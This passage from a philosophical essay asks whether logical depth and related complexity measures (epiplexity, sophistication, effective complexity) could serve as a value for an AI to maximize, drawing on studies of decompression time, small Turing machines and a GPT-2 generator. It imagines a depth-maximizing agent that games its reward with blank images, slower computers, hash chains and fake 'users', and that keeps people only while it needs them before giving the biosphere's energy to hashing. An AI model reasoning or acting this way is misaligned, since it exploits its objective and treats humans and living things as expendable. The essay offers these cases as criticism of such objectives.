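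However, the slowest image took only 2.46 times as long as the fastest, a difference of 0.095 seconds. If a photograph of a face contains evidence of billions of years of evolution, it should be deeper than a blank square by many orders of magnitude. PNG decompression times can't reveal such a gap, because the software decompresses any image in time roughly proportional to its size. The timings cover only this last and easiest step in producing the image. By the slow growth law, such a quick step can't add much depth, so whatever depth the photograph has must already be in the compressed file.

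Zenil and colleagues call decompression time a lower bound on depth, but it isn't reliable as either a lower or an upper bound. The compressed file may be far longer than the shortest program, and another program of about the same length might be faster. They acknowledge that a few extra bits might shorten the times, and suggest averaging over several compression methods.

### Running trillions of small machines

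Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, searched directly for the shortest programs instead of using compression software. They used Turing machines with five states and two symbols, each with a table of ten instructions. There are about 27 trillion such machines. After removing many that were mirror images of others or could not halt, they ran a random sample of 2.8 trillion on blank tapes, for up to 500 steps each. For each output string, they found the machine that produced it using the fewest instructions and took that machine's running time as the string's depth.

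This gave depths for 99,584 strings. They estimated complexity separately, from how often the machines produced each string, and counted a string half as common as one bit more complex. The correlation between depth and complexity was 0.41, but it fell to −0.06 after they controlled for string length. This fits the theory, in which the two measures are largely independent.

Individual strings fit less well. A string of 41 alternating ones and zeros took 441 steps, more than all but 710 of the others, although a simple loop can print it. The sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 41 is 441, so the machine may have swept back and forth, going two cells further each time. An irregular string of 13 symbols took only 29 steps. These strings are far shorter than the few thousand bits that depth requires, so the times mostly reflect how tiny machines happen to work.

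The 500-step limit is also a problem because it excludes machines that halt later. Soler-Toscano and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the running times and estimated that a halting machine has about a 6 × 10^−173 chance of running longer than 500 steps. But when they ran 12.3 billion random machines for up to 5,000 steps, 50 of them halted after step 500, and the slowest halting machine of this size takes about 47 million steps. Missing a few machines hardly affects an estimate of how common a string is, but these are the machines of most interest to a depth maximizer, because they run the longest.

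### What an agent rewarded by decompression time would build

The 256,000 bits of the thousand-part hash chain would make a black-and-white image about 506 pixels square. The image would look like noise, and PNG software couldn't shrink it but could open it in a fraction of a second. The agent would get the same score for it as for an image made from coin flips, even though the chain took 300 days to compute and is far deeper if no shortcut exists.

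In *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015) make a similar point about the digits of π, which ordinary compression software can't distinguish from noise because it detects only statistical patterns. They recommend small Turing machines instead, and use them to analyse the behaviour of ants, fruit flies and rats. But recognizing a hash chain this way would require trying programs of about 5,000 bits, and a machine with ten instructions is far too small for that.

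An agent rewarded by decompression time would therefore make larger images, because that is the easiest way to raise its score. It could fill its memory with white pixels and would have no reason to draw a face. In the 2010 tests, decompression time rose in proportion to image size even when the image was blank. Ignoring fixed overhead, a blank square of about 940 by 940 pixels would take as long to decompress as the most complex image in the study.

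If the image size were fixed, the agent would search for the pattern that the software decompresses most slowly, perhaps something like the random lines before they merged. Since the score is in seconds, the agent could also raise it by using a slower computer. One of the study's two laptops took twice as long as the other, so switching to it would raise the score almost as much as replacing a blank square with an image of a microprocessor.

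So the agent wouldn't build hash chains, but only because long computations barely affect its reward. It would have just as little reason to preserve the results of evolution.

### Epiplexity and pseudorandom output

A more promising approach is to ask how much structure a program with limited running time could find in some data. Finzi and colleagues call this amount epiplexity. Let X be a random source of n-bit strings and T a time limit, and consider the programs P that can calculate the probability of any such string within T. The best program is the one that minimizes

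|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to specify a string from the source, given the program's probabilities. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the source and the second is its time-bounded entropy. For coin flips, the best program is short and gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is about n. For a source that always produces zeros, both are close to zero.

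Sophistication, an older measure, also counts only the part of a description that states an object's regularities, but has no time limit. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that it is unstable too. For infinitely many strings, slightly increasing the permitted slack reduces sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length.

Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output has almost no epiplexity. Suppose polynomial-time tests can distinguish a generator's n output bits from coin flips with at most a tiny advantage ε. Then, for polynomial-time programs, the output's entropy is more than n − 2 − nε bits and its epiplexity is at most c + nε, where c is a constant. These bounds hold because any program that predicted the output noticeably better than chance could be used to distinguish it from coin flips.

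The theorem doesn't cover SHA-256 chains, but the same reasoning suggests that a spaced chain has almost no epiplexity if T is less than the seven hours needed to get from one digest to the next. If T were long enough to compute the whole chain, the best program would be the 5,000-bit one that generates it, so the epiplexity would be about 5,000 bits. Making the chain longer would not raise it. A million zeros, encrypted and then published with the key, would also have little epiplexity, because the best program needs only the decryption procedure.

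In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data. The network's loss is the average number of bits it needs to encode the next token, a small piece of data. The simpler of their two estimates is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 10 bits to 4 over a million tokens, the estimate is 3 million bits.

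They tried this on three cellular automata, training networks to predict the cells after 48 steps from a random starting row. The loss fell almost at once for rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, so there was little to learn. It didn't fall at all for rule 30, Wolfram's candidate for a computation without a shortcut. It kept falling slowly for rule 54, whose patterns move and collide, and only this rule had high epiplexity.

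The result can change with the time limit. In another experiment, with rule 54, the estimate first rose as the networks got more computing power, because they learned more about the moving patterns. It then fell abruptly once they had enough to simulate the rule step by step, which requires only a short program. There is also little proof that high values exist. Finzi and colleagues prove only that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the epiplexity of n-bit strings can grow at least as fast as a multiple of log n, and log n is about 20 for a million-bit string.

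### A text generator rewarded for epiplexity

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested what a program produces when its reward is an estimate of epiplexity. One copy of GPT-2, an early language model, wrote text as the generator, and a second copy, the learner, trained on it. The generator's reward for each batch was the resulting fall in the learner's loss on all the text generated so far. For comparison, they trained other generators with simpler rewards. Perplexity in the table measures how surprising the text is to the original GPT-2.

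| Reward for the generator | Perplexity of its text | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None (generator left unchanged) | 63.1 | 1.6% |
| Estimated epiplexity | 58.2 | 0.7% |
| Predictable text | 5.8 | 46.8% |
| Learning from the latest batch only | 169.7 | 0.2% |
| Real web text, for comparison | 25.4 | 3.4% |

The reward for predictable text led to endless repetition, and the reward based on the latest batch led to something close to noise. The generator rewarded for epiplexity avoided both extremes, as it should in theory.

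But its text was still ungrammatical, and learning from it made the learner slightly worse at predicting real web text. The learner's average score on a set of language tests rose from 73.9 to 76.7, but text from the unchanged generator raised it to 76.0. Su and colleagues consider such differences small compared with the random variation between runs. When both models started from random weights, there was essentially no improvement, so much of the text's resemblance to language probably came from GPT-2's earlier training on human writing.

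A stronger agent might move much further from human writing. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whether or not it is relevant to any task. Suppose the agent invented a city of a million people, gave each a random seven-digit telephone number, and repeatedly printed entries from the directory in random order. A large enough network would gradually memorize the numbers, which contain about 23 bits each, and its loss would fall. Judging by the loss curve, the agent would have produced at least 23 million bits of structure, even though the directory would be useless for finding real people.

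## How the cases compare and whether pointless depth can be excluded

A made-up telephone directory would have high epiplexity and a hash chain has high depth, but hardly anyone would want either. Whether an extra condition could exclude such objects without excluding what people value depends on how the deep objects differ. The table lists the main cases on a serial machine, assuming that no shortcut exists for π, the hash chain or the blockchain.

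| Object | Source of the depth | Status | Effect of a higher s | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary table for a century | Advancing the planets in small time steps | Estimated, at most about 2 × 10^11 steps | Falls to printing time well before s reaches the table's 44 million bits | Sailors, astronomers |
| A million bits of π after the first 10^15 | Reaching the starting point | Conjectured | Little change until s is near a million | Hardly anyone |
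| Halting sequence | Waiting for the slowest programs | Proved | None, if the initial part is long enough | Anyone with a question about a program, if they could obtain it |
| Genome of the made-up bacterium with 4,000 proteins | Selection among variants | Conjectured | About a thousandth left at s = 40,000 | The bacterium, biologists |
| Novel | Evolution, language, the author's work | Conjectured, with no estimate | Unknown | Readers |
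| Photograph of a face | The history behind the face | Estimated only by decompression time | Unknown | Viewers |
| Thousand spaced digests | Hashing in sequence | Conjectured, about 10^15 hashes | Half left at s = 128,000 | Almost nobody |
| Thousand intermediate results of LCS35 | None, because the primes give a shortcut | Almost certainly shallow | None | Almost nobody |
| A year of Bitcoin blocks | Searching for winning numbers | Conjectured, about 3 × 10^28 hashes | A thousandth left at s = 526,000 | People who rely on the ledger |
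| Bennett's diagonal string of N bits | Ruling out the output of fast programs | Proved, 2^N steps | Little change until s is near N/2 | Nobody |

Of the cases compared, only the halting sequence and the diagonal string are provably deep, and no physical agent could produce the halting sequence, or the diagonal string at any useful length. In the abstract of his 1988 paper, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Bennett asks under what conditions of noise, irreversibility and symmetry physical systems can imitate computers well enough to gain depth without limit. That question is easier to answer for hashing machines than for a pond, because hashing machines are already computers.

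The useful objects aren't the ones that best keep their depth as longer programs are allowed. According to Semenov and colleagues, Kolmogorov illustrated the trade-off between length and time with old mathematical tables, whose interpolation rules let printers omit entries that readers could work out. A program can likewise store a slow outer planet's position every few months and quickly fill in the days between, so the planetary table loses its depth early as the allowed program length grows.

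The bacterium loses more depth than the hash chain as the significance level s rises. At low s, its 4 × 10^14 tests are comparable to the chain's 10^15 hashes. At s = 128,000, the chain still has half its depth, but a program for the bacterium can store 32 of the 37 missing bits for each protein, which leaves about 90,000 tests in all. Raising s is meant to guard against lucky accidents, and selection in this example works through thousands of small pieces of luck. A cautious depth maximizer would therefore prefer the hash chain.

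### A year's energy for life, thought or hashing

Suppose the agent controls all the energy that photosynthesis captures, roughly 10^14 watts, for one year. If it leaves the energy to living things, they will perform about 3 × 10^31 nucleotide operations, based on the estimate of 10^24 per second.

If it runs hashing machines that use about 20 joules per trillion hashes, it can compute 1.6 × 10^32 hashes. Each hash takes roughly 100,000 single-bit operations, so the total is about 10^37 operations.

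Culture is harder to count. A brain uses about 20 watts, so the same energy would run five trillion brains, ignoring the large losses in turning sunlight into food. If each brain sends 10^15 signals between nerve cells per second, which is a rough guess, together they would send about 10^35 signals in the year.

By these counts, hashing performs about a hundred times as many operations as thinking and half a million times as many as evolution, but the counts are very uncertain. Simulating one signal in a brain might take hundreds of bit operations, which would make the total for brains about equal to the total for machines. Kurian's estimate of 10^60 operations over the history of life averages about 2.5 × 10^50 a year, which would put life far ahead of both.

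The more important question is how much of the work a concise program could skip. Nobody knows how to skip any steps in a hash chain, so its depth is close to the number of steps. But cells transcribe the same genes over and over, and most of a person's thoughts leave no trace in the culture. *Organized Complexity* is right that language, writing and science accumulate results, but that doesn't show what fraction of the work was needed to produce them. An agent that maximized expected depth might keep the living world because of a small chance that Kurian's count is the relevant one. By the same reasoning, it should protect large bodies of turbulent water, whose molecules also go through an enormous number of steps.

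Cells do have one advantage, their energy efficiency. A cell uses about 3 × 10^−19 joules to add an amino acid to a protein, while the hashing machine above uses about 2 × 10^−16 joules, several hundred times as much, for each bit operation. So the agent might eventually build its hashing machines out of molecules, but the machines wouldn't have to be alive.

### Living things or records

The agent would keep people for as long as it needed them to design chips and run power stations. It might keep the rest of the living world a little longer, as insurance against a shortcut for long computations with a small memory, such as P = PSPACE would give. The biosphere has performed about 10^41 nucleotide operations and holds about 10^38 bits of DNA, which is only about a thousand operations per bit, so a method whose running time grows with the size of the memory would save little. Most of that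 DNA consists of copies, though, so the insurance may be worth less than these figures suggest. Using several unrelated hash functions would take fewer resources, but it wouldn't protect against a shortcut that worked for all of them.

Records are different because they take so few resources to keep. If the depth of the biosphere were near 10^41 steps, the hashing machines would need about 6,000 years to replace it. An agent that could store a genome from every species, scans of people and copies of their books would have a strong reason to do so. Once it had stored them and could maintain its own machines, it would have little reason to leave any energy to the originals.

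That is the result under the global rule on a serial machine. Under the additive rule, the agent would find the string with the most depth per bit and fill its memory with copies. A spaced hash chain suits this well, because the agent can increase the spacing without making the record longer. The egalitarian rule might protect people if the components had to be living people, but the protection would then come from that requirement, whatever measure we used.

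Life compares best with a hash chain when depth is measured on a parallel machine. The Intel core can compute 1.3 × 10^15 hashes of a single chain in a year, and a million more cores would not lengthen it. The agent would therefore want one very fast chip and have much less use for the rest of the energy. A molecular simulation of a year of life takes about 3 × 10^22 sequential updates, which is more than the chain's sequential steps even if each hash takes 10,000 of them. However, this figure is only an upper limit on the depth that life adds.

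### Requiring sophistication as well

A hash chain seems pointless partly because there is so little in it, only about 5,000 bits of instructions however long it runs. Sophistication measures this. We describe a string x in two parts, first a finite set S of strings that share its regularities and then the position of x in a list of S, which takes log |S| bits. The sophistication of x, with a tolerance of c bits, is the length of the shortest adequate first part:

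Soph(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S and K(S) + log |S| ≤ K(x) + c }.

For example, suppose a coin that lands heads twice as often as tails is tossed a million times. S can be the set of all sequences of that length with the same number of tails. Stating that number takes about 20 bits, and stating the sequence's position in S takes about 918,000. The sequence is complex but has almost no sophistication. In a survey that Semenov and colleagues quote, the first part of a description of the Mona Lisa would give the picture "up to brush strokes".

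As Vereshchagin and Shen point out, a string x with a short description can't have high sophistication, since S can always be the set that contains only x. The hash chain's sophistication is therefore at most about 5,000 bits. Requiring a million bits would exclude every chain that a short program generates. But it would also exclude the best examples in favour of depth: the planetary table, the digits of π and the halting sequence for the first million programs, all of which have short descriptions.

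Organisms almost certainly don't pass, even though their descriptions are long. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that the probability of a randomized algorithm producing an n-bit string with more than α bits of sophistication is at most 2^−α times a power of n, ignoring differences of order log n in the tolerance and a constant factor that depends on the algorithm. If a randomized algorithm can simulate physics, this applies to evolution. The bound holds because the definition allows unlimited time for listing S. "Everything that the laws of physics could plausibly lead to after four billion years" is a short description of a huge set, and a genome is a typical member of it. All the work of selection goes into listing the set, and the definition doesn't count that work.

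An agent that maximized sophistication would look for roughly the same outputs as one that maximized depth. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* relates the two measures through the busy beaver function B(n), the longest that any halting program of up to n bits can run. We can convert a running time t into the length of the shortest program that halts after at least t steps. Bédard (2020) explains in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* that depth converted in this way equals sophistication, up to terms of order log n.

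After the conversion, every physical computation has a small depth. There are about 2^56 Turing machines with six states, so 56 bits and a fixed interpreter are enough to specify the slowest one known to halt, which runs longer than any computation the universe could perform. On this scale, 300 days of hashing and four billion years of evolution both have depths of a few dozen bits at most, apart from the interpreter. Bédard also shows that the converted depth of a pair (x, y) is the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y given x, so an agent would gain nothing by adding a second, unrelated computation of the same length.

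The strings that do have high sophistication include the antistochastic strings Bédard describes, for which no model does better than a plain list of bits until it specifies the string completely. Suppose such a string has a million bits and a complexity of 600,000. By a theorem of Alexey Milovanov, we can erase any 400,000 of its bits, and the rest will determine them with the help of a few dozen extra bits. But every program appreciably shorter than a million bits takes about B(600,000) steps to print the string, so for all practical purposes it is noise. Requiring high sophistication therefore excludes hash chains, but it also excludes everything else an agent could make, and the strings that meet the requirement are no more meaningful than hash chains.

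### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a similar measure, effective complexity, which uses probability distributions instead of sets. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) defines it precisely. A distribution E is a good theory of x if x is a typical outcome of E and K(E) + H(E) is not much larger than K(x). Here H(E) is the entropy of E, the average uncertainty, in bits, about its outcome. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among its good theories.

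Coin flips have almost none: for a million typical flips it is not much more than 20 bits. Ay and colleagues also prove that some n-bit strings have an effective complexity close to n. Their main theorem concerns everything between these extremes. Let m be the length of the shortest program for x, and let f be any increasing computable function. If x meets a mild technical condition and its effective complexity exceeds

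K(m) + K(s) + K(f) + a constant,

then the depth of x at level s is greater than f(m).

The proof is by contrapositive. Suppose some near-minimal program prints x in a reasonable time. The uniform distribution over all strings that programs of that length can print within that time has a short description, because specifying it takes only the length and the time limit. x is also a typical outcome of this distribution. The distribution is therefore a good and simple theory of x, so x has low effective complexity.

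The theorem is awkward for our purpose because f can grow extremely fast and still have a short description. Ay and colleagues suggest a tower of exponents of height m. For a string whose shortest program has a million bits, K(m) is a few dozen bits at most, and the other terms in the threshold don't depend on the string. An object with an effective complexity above this small threshold would have to be deeper than a tower of exponents a million levels high. No genome, novel or hash chain is nearly that deep, so their effective complexities are all at or below the threshold, as are those of the coin flips. Ay and colleagues compare the jump in required depth at the threshold to a phase transition.

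Ordinary objects can score higher if we restrict which theories of them are allowed. Ay and colleagues let a scientist reject theories under which some important feature of x would be a coincidence. Their example is a physicist who accepts only theories of the universe that account for the fine-structure constant being about 1/137. Similarly, a biologist could accept only theories that account for an organism's ability to reproduce, and an admirer of novels could accept only theories that account for a novel's plot.

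But a second version of the theorem covers such constraints, provided that an algorithm can check them and that mixtures of acceptable theories are also acceptable. The threshold then rises only by the length of the constraint's description. If someone needs fifty pages to list the features that matter, the effective complexity of a physically possible object can rise by about fifty pages at most. The biologist and the reader have to supply the standard for what matters, and the measure can't add much to it.

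### Usefulness, variety and who decides

Variety is the easiest condition for a depth maximizer to meet. It can start its chains from different seeds, or change a constant in SHA-256 to get a new hash function. Any two of the resulting chains would differ in about half their bits. Surely a million such strings are all of one kind, and a meadow with forty species is more varied, but saying so relies on a judgement about which differences matter.

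Weak usefulness is a formal version of usefulness, but neither tables nor genomes have it. Usefulness in the ordinary sense can change over time. Vidal and Delahaye argue for keeping complex things that have no present use, and mention number theory, which cryptographers came to need, and noncoding DNA, which later generations may activate. An agent could make the same argument for keeping its digests.

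One answer is that nobody needs to store digests in advance. Anyone who needs digest number 2^40 can compute it in seven hours from a page or two of instructions, whereas nobody has instructions for rebuilding an extinct beetle. This is a good reason to save the beetle first, but the reason depends on what people know how to do, which doesn't affect depth.

Then somebody has to judge what counts as use. If the agent judges, it can write a billion small programs that each request the next digest, and every digest will have a user. If people judge, this trick fails, and the agent would probably keep much of what we would want it to keep. Zenil holds that an AI should adopt only an ethical framework that people are willing to adopt, which is one way to let people decide. But depth then plays very little part in deciding what is valuable. Bennett wanted to know whether the theory of computation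 could supply a criterion of value that doesn't centre on human beings, and a panel of human judges is not such a criterion. Measuring depth relative to humanity was an attempt to build the human standpoint into the formula instead, but it allowed an archive or a set of illegible hashes to score as well as a living civilization.

### Depth as evidence

A defender can accept all this and still hold that depth might be evidence of value, or a condition for it, without being the thing to maximize. Bennett did propose depth in 1988 as "a formal measure of value", but some of his wording is more careful. In a passage that Semenov and colleagues quote, he says that if every comparably concise program for an output is slow, the slowness is "evidence of the nontriviality" of the output. Szabo claims only that depth comes closer to measuring value than a count of bits does.

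This seems right as a claim about the things we find around us. Suppose explorers find 1,000 deep records on a planet, and 900 of them turn out to be the work of living things or their cultures. Depth would be an excellent guide to where to look. But suppose a depth maximizer then adds a million hash chains. A deep record chosen at random would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being worth reading. Depth is good evidence that a record is worth reading only while nobody is producing depth for its own sake. A commenter on Benthall's first post made a related point with a machine that counts smiling people on camera. The futures we like best would have high counts, but not the highest.

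Requiring a minimum depth is safer than maximizing depth, because an agent has no reason to go on hashing once it reaches the minimum. The requirement would exclude a universe of crystal or static and leave other standards to decide among the remaining options. Some valuable things would probably fail it, though. Maxwell's equations are too short to be deep, and relieving someone's pain may leave no deep record. The requirement is more plausible for whole civilizations, since it is hard to imagine a good one with a shallow history.

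The other reply, which is also partly true, is that pointless deep strings are worth something. People spent decades finding out how long a five-state Turing machine can run before it halts, and they were pleased to have the answer, although nobody needs the machine. The first long hash chain might be interesting in the same way, but the ten-thousandth would not be, and this matters a great deal for an agent with enough computing power to make many of them. If every unit of the chains' depth had the same small value, and hashing produced a million times as much depth as a civilization did, the chains would be worth more than the civilization unless their depth was worth no more than a millionth as much per unit. The defender therefore needs the value of further chains to shrink towards nothing, even though each one can be as deep as the first.

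The reply is stronger for strings of unknown origin. If astronomers received a long signal and somehow had good reason to think it was deep, they couldn't tell at first whether it was a hash chain or an encoded library, so they would be right to keep it. That reason doesn't apply to the agent's own hash chains, because the agent knows how it made them.
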